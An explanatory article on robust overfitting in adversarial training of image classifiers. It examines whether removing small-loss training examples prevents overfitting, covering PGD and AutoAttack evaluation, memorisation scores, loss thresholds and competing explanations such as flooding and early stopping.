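# Small-loss training examples as a test for memorisation and overfitting in adversarial training

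## What is robust overfitting, and what does the loss on one example show?

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to classify inputs correctly after someone has tampered with them. With an ordinary image classifier, an attacker who knows the network can make it misclassify an image by changing the image so slightly that a person sees no difference. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training generates these examples throughout training and fits the network to them using their correct labels.

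Adversarial training is among the strongest defences known, but past a certain point, further training keeps raising accuracy on attacked training images while accuracy on attacked test images falls. This is called robust overfitting, and researchers do not agree on its cause. One way to look for the cause is to use the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a single image. The experimenter removes or alters the training examples whose loss is below a chosen threshold, then checks whether accuracy on attacked test images still falls. The results bear less directly on memorisation, because an example can have a small loss without the network having memorised it.

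### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed adversarial training as two optimisation problems, one nested inside the other. For a training set of n images, the objective is:

$$\min_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_w(x_i'),\, y_i\big)$$

x is a training image, y is its label, and w is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The network f turns an image into a probability for each class, and the loss ℓ is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. The perturbed image is x′. The condition under "max" prevents the attacker from changing any pixel value by more than ε, the perturbation budget. The usual budget is 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image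 file.

The inner maximisation is the attacker's job, which is to find the allowed version of each image with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the trainer's, which is to find weights that keep even those worst versions at a low loss. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the trainer approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small update:

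$$x^{k} = \Pi\Big(x^{k-1} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}\, \ell(f_w(x^{k-1}),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss, and how fast the loss rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each pixel value moves up or down by the same step size α. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. A common setting is ten steps of 2/255 from a random starting point. Four steps in one direction would take a pixel value from its original level to the edge of the budget, so ten steps leave some room to change direction.

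After the attack, the trainer computes the loss on the perturbed image and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The perturbation depends on the current weights, so the attack has to run again for every batch, and the same image gets a different perturbation each time it appears.

The loss that PGD finds is a reasonable stand-in for the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many different perturbed images, but their losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The search could still have missed a rare perturbation with a much higher loss.

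### The fall in robust accuracy

In deep learning, people usually train for as long as possible, because performance on test images tends to keep improving even after the network fits its training images perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this does not hold for adversarial training. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images, and cut the learning rate (the size of each weight update) tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. The error rate on attacked test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

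By contrast, error on unperturbed test images fell slightly, from 13.9% at the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to 13.4% at the end of training. Someone tracking only ordinary accuracy would not have noticed the overfitting.

The timing suggested that the learning-rate cut might be the cause, so Rice and colleagues tried gentler schedules, including linear and cosine decay. The test curves became smoother but still eventually turned upwards, and none reached as good a best point as the abrupt cut did. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs for which they started from a lower learning rate, test performance began to decline before any cut. A low learning rate therefore seems to matter more than a sudden drop, though on CIFAR-10 the overfitting usually starts at the first cut.

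Bigger networks did better overall but still got worse between their best checkpoint and their last. Neither penalties on large weights nor two common ways of altering the training images beat early stopping. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best checkpoint, reached 42.3% error, slightly better than the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a newer method, on the same architecture. Early stopping avoids the decline but does not show what the later epochs do to the network.

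Rice and colleagues also distinguished robust overfitting from "catastrophic overfitting", which occurs in networks trained against a weak single-step attack. A stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting, but robust overfitting is not visible on the training set.

Recent papers still report robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows the same divergence between training and test curves, which is milder at a perturbation budget of 2/255 than at larger budgets. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

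Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, trained a baseline PreAct ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with the same two learning-rate cuts. Its robust accuracy under PGD-20, a 20-step version of the attack used for testing, peaked at 52.29% and ended at 44.43%. This drop, called the best-last gap, is the usual measure of robust overfitting. Here it is 7.86 percentage points, so under attack the final network gets nearly 800 more of the 10,000 test images wrong than it did at its peak. Results varied by less than 0.6 points across five runs, so chance does not explain the gap.

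Accuracy on attacked training images, by contrast, rises. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 without explicit regularisation and reached almost 100% accuracy on attacked training images. One training method produced the same result even when the labels were random.

### Why two attacks

Yu and colleagues also tested their baseline with AutoAttack, under which its accuracy fell from a best of 47.99% to 42.08% at the end of training. Both accuracies are lower than under PGD-20, and the drop of 5.91 points is somewhat smaller.

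The second test is necessary because robust accuracy is only as trustworthy as the attack used to measure it. If PGD fails to fool the network, either no harmful perturbation exists within the budget or PGD missed it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of these misses to PGD's fixed step size and to the loss it tries to raise. When a network gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Scaling up a network's raw outputs can cause this, because it makes the network more confident without changing its decisions. PGD had been almost useless against one published network, but it began to work after Croce and Hein undid the scaling.

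Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the network's outputs. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's decision, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four. Robust accuracy for the CIFAR-10 network of Rice and colleagues fell modestly, from a reported 58% to 53.42%. For one other defence it fell from 66.9% to 26.93%.

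The risk is real in experiments that interfere with small-loss examples. Yu and colleagues built a training variant that scales up the loss on those examples. It scored 56.90% under PGD-20, which alone would have looked like an improvement on the baseline, but only 28.12% under AutoAttack.

### The loss on one example

The loss in all these experiments is the cross-entropy, which for a single image is ℓ = −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true class. The loss is 0 when p = 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The adversarial loss is computed on the perturbed image, and the natural loss on the original. The worst-case adversarial loss can never be lower than the natural loss, because an attacker may leave the image unchanged. "Small-loss" refers to the adversarial loss unless stated otherwise.

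Take a batch of five attacked images from a ten-class problem such as CIFAR-10:

| Probability of true class | Loss | Below 1.5? | Below 1.7? | Classified correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | yes | yes | depends on the other classes |
| 0.20 | 1.61 | no | yes | depends on the other classes |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | no | no | no |

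A threshold of 1.5, which Yu and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10, selects three of the five images, and a threshold of 1.7 selects four. The average loss of the batch is 1.31, which does not show how much the losses of the individual images differ.

A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.22 for the true class, not much more than twice that of a blind guess among ten classes. In the third image, the true class has p = 0.25, which gives a loss of 1.39. If the other nine classes share the remaining 0.75 evenly, each gets about 0.08 and the network answers correctly. If one of them gets 0.30, the network is wrong, and the loss is the same. Only a loss below ln 2, about 0.69, guarantees a correct answer, because the true class then holds more than half of the total probability. With ten classes, a loss above ln 10, about 2.30, guarantees an error. Between those values the network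 may be right or wrong, and both small-loss thresholds lie in this range. A group of small-loss examples can therefore contain images on which the attack has succeeded.

Which images are in the group also changes. The loss on an image depends on the current weights and the attack's random starting point, so an image just under the threshold in one epoch may be just over it in the next.

### What counts as memorisation

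It is tempting to read a very small loss as a sign that the network has memorised the image. The standard definition of memorisation makes no reference to loss, however. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined it by asking what would happen if the example had never been in the training set:

$$\operatorname{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}\big[h(x_i) = y_i\big] \;-\; \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}\big[h(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

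A is the training procedure, S is the training set, and S with \\i is the same set without example i. The trained network, h, differs from run to run because training involves chance. The first term is the share of runs that label example i correctly when it was in the training set, and the second is the share that do so when it was left out. Feldman treats a label as memorised when the difference exceeds a fixed constant, such as 0.5.

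Two training images can have the same loss when only one of them is memorised. Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on both images, so each has a loss of 0.05. One shows a typical frog, and networks trained without it still label it correctly 98% of the time. The other shows a frog from an odd angle, and networks trained without it label it correctly 10% of the time. If every network trained with the images labels both correctly, their memorisation scores are 1 − 0.98 = 0.02 and 1 − 0.10 = 0.90.

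Real data contain many such pairs. Dodd, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The Tail Tells All*, studied attacks that try to work out whether a given image was in a network's training set. In non-adversarial training, the images most exposed to these attacks had low losses in the network under study and high average losses in comparison networks trained without them. Training on these images had moved their losses from the high end of the distribution to the low end, among those of easy images. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, plotted the loss of an easy and a hard peacock photograph during training. The easy one's loss dropped early and stayed low. The hard one's stayed high for much longer before it also dropped, so a single measurement late in training would not show the difference between them.

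Computing the leave-one-out score directly would take too many training runs to be practical. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimate that a reasonably precise score for each of 50,000 images would take millions. For CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, they instead trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared those trained with a given image to those trained without it. That is still a lot of training, and adversarial training requires several times more computation per run.

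Feldman's memorisation score, averaged over the training set, equals in expectation the gap between training and test accuracy. This also holds if "correct" means correct under attack. A network with almost 100% robust accuracy on its training images and about 50% on test images must therefore have an average score near 0.5, so it has certainly memorised on a large scale. Neither this average nor a loss threshold alone can identify which images account for the memorisation.

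Memorisation is not always harmful, because memorising a rare view of a frog helps a model recognise other rare views of frogs. Feldman and Zhang estimated that about 32% of the images in ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Many of these images were unusual but correctly labelled, while others were outliers or mislabelled. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing a random group of the same size.

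That benefit may not extend to robustness. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021) studied the atypical images in CIFAR-100, the roughly 40% with memorisation scores above 0.15. Adversarially trained networks fitted most of these images even under attack, with robust accuracy of about 80% for a smaller network and about 100% for a larger one. Fitting them helped with similar test images that were unaltered, but barely helped with ones that had been adversarially perturbed.

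## Does removing small-loss examples stop robust overfitting?

Yu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 without the examples that had small adversarial losses, and robust test accuracy no longer fell late in training. It still fell when they left out the examples with large losses instead. They concluded that small-loss examples cause robust overfitting. A simpler possible explanation is that a network never fits its training set closely if training skips every example it already handles fairly well, and this might prevent overfitting regardless of which examples those are.

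### Losses under weak and strong attacks

Yu and colleagues first compared adversarial training that overfits with adversarial training that doesn't. They trained an 18-layer network with perturbation budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, in units of 1/255, and tested each trained network against attacks with the same budget. A budget of 0 is ordinary training. Robust test accuracy fell substantially late in training with large budgets but did not fall with small ones.

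Yu and colleagues then sorted the training examples by adversarial loss. Under weak attacks (budgets of 0 to 2 in their plots), most examples had small losses. Under strong attacks (budgets of 4 to 10), the losses were more spread out, with considerable shares of both small and large ones.

This difference has two opposite interpretations. Large-loss examples are common where there is overfitting and rare where there is none, so they may be the cause, and removing them would then make strong-attack training resemble weak-attack training. Alternatively, the small-loss examples may be the anomaly, because a strong attack is supposed to produce large losses but has had little effect on these images despite its large budget. Yu and colleagues tested both interpretations experimentally.

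The comparison alone could not establish whether small-loss examples cause robust overfitting, because raising the budget makes the whole task harder as well as changing the spread of losses. It does show that small losses are not enough to cause robust overfitting, since training against weak attacks produces many of them and no fall in robust accuracy. Any claim that small-loss examples are harmful must therefore be limited to strong attacks, as Yu and colleagues' claim is.

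In a follow-up, *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023) describe overfitting as rising at first and then declining as the budget increases. They attribute the decline to the network's difficulty in fitting the attacked training images when the budget is very large, which keeps its performance on training and test images closer together. If they are right, overfitting depends on how much better the network performs on training images than on test images, and a small training loss is one sign of that gap.

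### Removing each group

For the removals, Yu and colleagues fixed the budget at 8/255 and kept the 18-layer network and CIFAR-10. Training followed the same 200-epoch schedule as their baseline. They call the procedure data ablation. It operates on one batch at a time. After attacking the images as usual, the trainer ignores those whose loss is in the chosen range. For small-loss removal, the quantity that the weight update reduces is:

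$$L = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[\ell_i \ge \ell_{\min}] \; \ell_i$$

Here m is the number of images in the batch, ℓ_i is the adversarial loss on image i, and ℓ_min is the loss threshold. The bracketed term is 1 for an image at or above the threshold and 0 for an image below it. The five images in the previous section's batch had losses of 0.05, 0.51, 1.39, 1.61 and 3.00. With a threshold of 1.5, only the last two affect the weights, so L is 4.61 ÷ 5, or about 0.92, instead of the full average of 1.31.

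Yu and colleagues tried several loss ranges for each kind of removal. The removal script they describe in their public code appears from its name to use a range of 0 to 1.5, the same threshold they use elsewhere for CIFAR-10.

Robust test accuracy still fell substantially when large-loss examples were removed starting at about epoch 100, just before robust overfitting normally begins. Making the losses look more like those of weak-attack training therefore did not help. Removing small-loss examples, starting at the beginning of training, eliminated the fall.

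Yu and colleagues report these results as curves of robust test accuracy during training, without a table of best and last values. They do not name the attack used for the curves, only that it had the same budget as the training attack. Their tables use PGD-20 and AutoAttack. AutoAttack is slow to run on many checkpoints, so the curves probably come from PGD, which can overstate robustness. AutoAttack revealed such an overstatement in their loss-scaling variant. The risk is less obvious here, because removing data does not push the network towards very confident predictions, but only testing the ablated networks with a stronger attack could rule it out.

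Yu and colleagues found the same result when they repeated both removals in four other settings: CIFAR-100, SVHN, CIFAR-10 with a larger network (Wide ResNet-34-10), and CIFAR-10 with the attacker limited by the L2 norm instead. This norm is the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. The table shows how far robust accuracy, measured with PGD-20, fell in each setting under ordinary adversarial training.

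| Setting | Best (%) | Last (%) | Best-last gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 18-layer network | 28.01 | 20.39 | 7.62 |
| SVHN, 18-layer network | 52.88 | 45.29 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34-10 | 55.57 | 47.37 | 8.20 |
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer network, L2 norm | 69.27 | 65.86 | 3.41 |

Removing small-loss examples eliminated the fall in all four replications, while removing large-loss examples left it almost unchanged. The L2 result is slightly weaker evidence because there was less than half as much overfitting to eliminate. The agreement makes it unlikely that the finding is specific to one dataset or network, but it doesn't help explain the finding, because every replication used the same removal procedure and so shares any weaknesses it has.

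### Original and transformed small-loss examples

Yu and colleagues split small-loss training images into two groups, based on when their loss fell below a threshold. Original small-loss examples were already below it before the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, while transformed ones fell below it afterwards. Yu and colleagues removed each group separately and found that robust overfitting was mainly due to the transformed examples.

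Their tentative explanation is that the attack's budget is fixed while the network becomes more robust during training, so the attack does less and less damage. Once the perturbed images are weak enough, training on them does harm.

That explanation needs qualifying, because after the first cut the network becomes more robust only on its training images, while its robust accuracy on test images falls. The transformed examples are therefore part of the widening gap between training and test performance, and one would expect many of them in any overfitting network, whatever the cause. But the removal experiment provides evidence that a correlation could not, because excluding these examples from further weight updates prevents most of the fall in robust test accuracy, so those updates contribute to it.

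When only the transformed examples are removed, the original ones stay in training for another 100 epochs, and the network can push their losses closer to zero. This apparently does comparatively little harm, so a very low loss is not damaging in itself. The harm seems to depend on when the network reached that loss, and perhaps on how difficult it was to reach.

The comparison would be stronger if the two groups had been the same size. There are more small-loss examples after the learning-rate cut, so removing them could have a larger effect simply because more examples are removed. Yu and colleagues treat all small-loss examples alike in their later experiments, but they are careful to blame only "some" of them for robust overfitting. Yu uses the same wording in a 2024 doctoral thesis, *Exploring Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*.

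### Does the starting time matter?

In their two main experiments, Yu and colleagues removed small-loss examples from the start of training but large-loss examples only from about epoch 100. The two networks had therefore been trained very differently by epoch 100, and the later stability of the one without small-loss examples might have come from those first 100 epochs.

Yu and colleagues delayed the removal of large-loss examples to keep the optimisation stable. An untrained network with ten classes gives each class a probability of around 0.10, so its loss is about 2.30 on almost every image. Removing examples with losses that large would discard nearly the whole training set in the first epoch, leaving the network almost nothing to learn from. But few examples have losses below 1.5 at first, so a rule that removes those takes effect gradually as the network improves.

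A 2023 follow-up by Yu and colleagues shows that removing small-loss examples can reduce robust overfitting even if removal doesn't start early. They trained two networks in the same way up to epoch 100, then began removing examples with losses below 1.5 from the second network's training. The first network overfitted severely, and the second overfitted much less. They report similar effects with other datasets, networks and variants of adversarial training. However, they say that removal significantly relieves overfitting, whereas the 2022 work reported that it eliminated overfitting, so what happens in the first 100 epochs may still matter.

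Although both removals start at the same epoch, the small-loss and large-loss ranges may contain different numbers of images, and these numbers change throughout training. Unlike removing large losses, removing small losses also limits how closely the network can fit any image.

### A floor under the training loss

In data ablation, a removed image can return to training. Suppose an image has a loss of 1.6. The network trains on it and the loss drops to 1.4, so the trainer skips it the next time it appears. Meanwhile, updates from other images keep changing the weights, and some of these changes raise the skipped image's loss. Once the loss reaches 1.55, the image is back in training. Images can go in and out like this for the rest of the run.

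The effect is the same as changing what the network is asked to achieve. An image below the threshold produces no weight update, and a constant would produce none either, so data ablation behaves like the following objective:

$$\min_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(\ell_i, \, \ell_{\min})$$

Once an example's loss falls below ℓ_min, training no longer lowers it directly. Ordinary adversarial training has no such threshold. The loss can still fall further, because learning from one image of a frog may help the network classify another. With a threshold of 1.5, training can stop directly lowering an image's loss before the network classifies that image correctly under attack.

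This makes the main result less surprising, because overfitting requires a network to fit its training images closely, and the ablated training does little to encourage that. Removing large-loss examples doesn't stop overfitting, but this doesn't count against the explanation, because training can still push the losses on the remaining images towards zero. The pattern that Yu and colleagues observed is predicted both by the claim that small-loss examples are harmful and by the claim that close fitting is harmful.

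Other work makes the fitting explanation plausible. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* treats adversarial training as a contest between the trainer and the attacker, and attributes robust overfitting to the learning-rate cut, which strengthens the trainer's ability to memorise. The network then memorises features of the training images that fail under attack on new images. Li and Li (2025) reach a related theoretical conclusion in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They prove that, in the setting they analyse, training goes through three stages and ends with the network memorising how to resist attacks on its training data. A floor under the loss would limit this late fitting without needing to know which images are responsible.

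Early stopping does something similar by ending training before the losses get very low. The transformed examples are the images whose losses were still above the threshold at the first cut. Early stopping usually picks a checkpoint shortly after that cut, when many of these losses would still be above the threshold. Ignoring the transformed examples once their losses fall below it therefore keeps the network closer to the one early stopping would select.

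The natural comparison for removal is early stopping, because none of the other remedies Rice and colleagues tried clearly beat it when used alone. A removal run that ends at the level of the baseline's best checkpoint has avoided the decline but gained no robustness over early stopping. Yu and colleagues advise against removing small-loss examples as a remedy because it shrinks the training set. They raised the losses of those examples instead.

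A closer relative of data ablation is flooding, a method for ordinary training. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, argued that a network gains nothing by continuing to reduce its training loss after it has learned to classify every training image correctly, and may lose accuracy on test data as it grows overconfident. They proposed holding the average loss near a small positive value b, which they call the flood level:

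$$\tilde{J}(w) = |J(w) - b| + b$$

J is the usual average loss. While it is above b, training proceeds normally. When J drops below b, the sign of the gradient flips, and the next update raises the loss. The average loss then moves up and down around b while the weights continue to change. Ishida and colleagues expected the weights to drift towards a flatter region, where small changes to them hardly affect the loss, and they measured this flattening. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the test loss began to decrease again.

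They also point out that the best epoch for early stopping depends on the random details of a run, whereas flooding requires no choice of epoch. Flooding performed better than early stopping in their experiments. By analogy, data ablation could rely on the same general effect as early stopping and still lead to a different network, because the weights keep changing for another 100 epochs.

Flooding and data ablation treat individual images differently. The batch of five has an average loss of 1.31, so flooding with a flood level of 1.5 would raise the loss of the batch as a whole. The update would include a push towards a higher loss on the image with a loss of 3.00, even though the network is already getting that image badly wrong. Data ablation with the same threshold would lower the losses of 1.61 and 3.00 and leave the other three images alone. The flood level b and the ablation threshold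 are also not really comparable, because Ishida and colleagues intended b to be small enough for the network to go on classifying all its training images correctly, and 1.5 is far too high to ensure that.

This difference suggests a test in which flooding holds the average adversarial loss at the level it reaches under data ablation, without singling out any examples. If robust accuracy stopped falling, the limit on fitting would matter much more than the choice of small-loss examples. If it kept falling, the choice of examples would matter more. Ishida and colleagues studied ordinary training, so their results do not show which would happen.

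Some evidence already counts against the simplest version of the fitting explanation, in which fitting any image too closely does harm. The original small-loss examples account for little of the overfitting, even though the network can still fit them closely when only the transformed ones are removed. A better version would be that the harm comes from fitting the images that the network learns late. The two explanations would then nearly agree, since both attribute the harm to the updates that the transformed examples produce after the learning-rate cut.

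### Removing random examples instead

One control is to count the images in each batch whose loss is below the threshold, then remove that many images from the batch at random. The network would learn from as many images per batch as it does when small-loss images are removed, but nothing would stop it from fitting any image closely.

Such a control would also help account for a side effect of the procedure. In Yu and colleagues' algorithm as written, ignored images count as zeros in an average over the full batch, so the weight updates shrink as more images fall below the threshold. The standard penalty on large weights does not shrink with them, so it becomes relatively stronger. Removing the same number of images at random would shrink the updates only roughly as much, because images with larger losses tend to produce larger updates.

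If half of each batch were removed at random, every image would still be used in about 50 of the last 100 epochs. The network might overfit more slowly, but there is no clear reason for the overfitting to disappear. Yu and colleagues did not run this control, so their results alone cannot rule out that having fewer examples per update helps prevent overfitting.

The nearest substitute comes from Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*. They ranked the training images by how often a network classified them correctly under attack over the whole of training:

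$$s(x) = \frac{\text{number of epochs in which } x \text{ is classified correctly under attack}}{\text{total number of epochs}}$$

Images with a low score are hard examples, and many of them also look ambiguous to people. The researchers removed images starting with the lowest scores and trained a network from scratch on the rest. For comparison, they removed the same number of images at random. Robust overfitting generally remained prominent after random removal, however many images were left. When they removed the hardest images first, it disappeared once about 30% of CIFAR-10 was gone for PGD training and about 50% for TRADES.

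This is good evidence that a smaller training set does not stop robust overfitting by itself, so having fewer examples probably does not explain Yu and colleagues' result. It is not an exact control, because the images were left out for the whole of training, whereas data ablation chooses which examples to remove in each batch.

The same experiment seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that removing large-loss examples did not help at all, since hard examples are the most likely to have large losses. The results can both hold because the procedures differ. In their data-quality experiments, Dong and colleagues identified hard images from complete training runs and excluded them entirely, whereas Yu and colleagues removed images according to their current loss. A hard image whose loss left the removed range would have returned to training, and the network could then have fitted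 it closely.

Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022) compared all three kinds of removal at equal sizes in *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning*, which aimed to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training by discarding part of the data. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, using a quick single-step attack instead of PGD. At epoch 3 they permanently discarded a share of the images, either those with the lowest losses, those with the highest, or a random selection. They tested the trained networks with AutoAttack.

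Training on all the data gave a robust accuracy of 44.59%. Discarding a random 20% of the images lowered it to 39.63%, and discarding a random 60% lowered it to 33.54%, each averaged over 30 runs. Discarding high-loss images reduced robustness only slightly more than discarding random ones. Discarding low-loss images did by far the most harm, both to robustness and to accuracy on unperturbed images.

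This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that small-loss examples are bad for robustness. Kaufmann and colleagues measured how robust the network was after training, not how far its robustness had fallen from its best checkpoint, and a network that never becomes very robust can avoid that fall. An image with a low loss at epoch 3 is also one that the network learned almost immediately, so it has more in common with the original small-loss examples than with the transformed ones, which Yu and colleagues found to be the main source of overfitting.

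Whether the removal is permanent probably matters too. A network trained without its easiest images has to learn what a typical frog looks like from the unusual ones that remain and any mislabelled ones. Data ablation avoids this problem because it returns an image of a typical frog to training as soon as the network starts to get worse at recognising it.

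## How does the choice of threshold change the overfitting observed?

No theory determines the loss threshold used in the removal experiments. Yu and colleagues say that the right value varies with the perturbation budget and the task, and they advise tuning it carefully. The values chosen in their experiments and later ones range from 0.7 to 7.0. The case against small-loss examples would be weak if robust overfitting disappeared at only one threshold, but if it disappeared at almost any threshold, the choice of threshold would not be isolating a particular group of harmful examples.

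### Thresholds as probabilities

A loss of t means that the network gives the true class a probability of e^(−t). How good that is depends on the number of classes, C. A network that guesses uniformly, giving every class a probability of 1/C, has a loss of ln C. This uniform loss is 2.30 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 4.61 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and 5.30 for the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet.

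The thresholds in the table come from three related papers. Yu and colleagues used 1.5 and 4.0 in their 2022 experiments. Yu, Han and colleagues used 1.7 and 4.0 in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022). The other values are thresholds, t, that Yu and colleagues tuned for each setting in the 2024 version of the follow-up on the onset of robust overfitting.

Some rows use training methods that already resist overfitting. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) computes each update at weights shifted slightly to increase the loss. Minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT) raises the loss on small-loss examples instead of removing them.

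| Setting | Threshold t | e^(−t) | t ÷ ln C | e^(−t) as a multiple of 1/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MLCAT | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, MLCAT or AWP | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10, AWP | 1.1 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 1.7 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 network | 1.8 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 1.9 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
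| CIFAR-100 | 3.5 | 0.030 | 0.76 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.0 | 0.018 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.2 | 0.015 | 0.91 | 1.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 7.0 | 0.0009 | 1.32 | 0.2 |

The thresholds of 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 on CIFAR-100 are each about 0.6 below the loss of a uniform prediction, so in both cases an example counts as small-loss once the true class gets more than about 1.8 times the probability of a blind guess. The higher CIFAR-100 threshold therefore mostly reflects the larger number of classes. A loss of 4.0 corresponds to a true-class probability of about 0.018, which is enough for a correct answer on CIFAR-100 if the other 99 classes share the remainder evenly.

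It would be convenient if "ln C minus 0.6" worked for every dataset. For Tiny-ImageNet it gives 4.7, and Yu and colleagues used 7.0.

At a threshold of 7.0, the small-loss group includes images that the network fits poorly. When an image's loss is between 5.30 and 7.0, the network misclassifies it under attack and gives the true class a lower probability than a blind guess would. The threshold excludes only images whose true class gets a probability below about 1 in 1,100.

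Removal could not work with such a threshold, because if ℓ_min is higher than ln C, an untrained network that gives every class the same probability already has all its losses below ℓ_min. Yu and colleagues could use 7.0 because they kept the small-loss images in training and attacked them with a doubled budget of 16/255. The best-last gap under PGD-20 then fell from 5.70 points to 1.72, and the best AutoAttack accuracy rose from 17.10% to 17.91%. Since few images are likely to have losses above 7.0, nearly all of them probably received the stronger attack, so the result gives little support to the claim that small-loss examples in particular cause overfitting.

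At the low end of the range, a threshold of 0.7 is very close to ln 2, so unlike 1.5 it selects almost only images that the network classifies correctly under attack.

*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (Hameed and Buesser, 2022) helps to explain why AWP and MLCAT need lower thresholds. It reports the adversarial losses of CIFAR-10 training images for 18-layer networks. In ordinary adversarial training, the share of images with losses below 0.5 grew to more than 40% after the first learning-rate cut. With the weight-perturbing version of MLCAT, the share was only 20% at epoch 200, and the average probability of the true class was about 0.4. MLCAT already keeps many losses from becoming small, so a further treatment probably helps only with the images that still reach very small losses. Treating more images would add side effects when there is little overfitting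 left to prevent.

The best threshold also depends on the network and the training method, even on a single dataset. On CIFAR-10, the threshold for VGG-16, an older network design, is 1.8. For the TRADES training method, Yu and colleagues used 1.5 in 2022, then 2.0 and 1.9 in the two versions of the follow-up.

### What happens as the threshold rises

Yu and colleagues trained the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with values of ℓ_min from 0 to 3.0. They used MLCAT rather than removal for these runs, and raised the small losses either by multiplying them or by perturbing the weights.

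The best-last gap shrank as the threshold rose. Robust accuracy at first climbed above that of ordinary adversarial training, but it declined once the threshold passed 1.5, and eventually training collapsed. Yu and colleagues conclude that the treatments themselves harm robustness, and that they help overall only when they prevent enough overfitting to outweigh that harm.

The gap alone is a poor guide to whether a threshold is good. On CIFAR-100, with a threshold of 4.0, multiplying the small losses cut the PGD-20 gap from 7.62 points to 1.95. But the best robust accuracy was 20.09%, below the 20.39% that the ordinary network scored at the end of training, after it had overfitted.

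Yu and colleagues repeated the sweep with thresholds from 0 to 3.0 on SVHN and from 0 to 5.0 on CIFAR-100. The gap again narrowed consistently as the threshold rose, and the weight-perturbing version of MLCAT was more robust than ordinary adversarial training over a wide range of thresholds. They chose thresholds of 1.5 for SVHN and 4.0 for CIFAR-100.

If the threshold ℓ_min is at or below 0, no example falls under it, because cross-entropy is never negative, and the procedure is ordinary adversarial training. As ℓ_min tends to infinity, every example falls under it. Removing these examples would then leave the network with nothing to learn from, while MLCAT would raise the loss on all of them. In MLCAT's weight-perturbing version, this amounts to AWP.

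The collapse at high thresholds may come from disturbing the weights too much, whichever examples the threshold selects. Yu and colleagues report that AWP also collapses if they scale the perturbation for the whole network at once instead of layer by layer.

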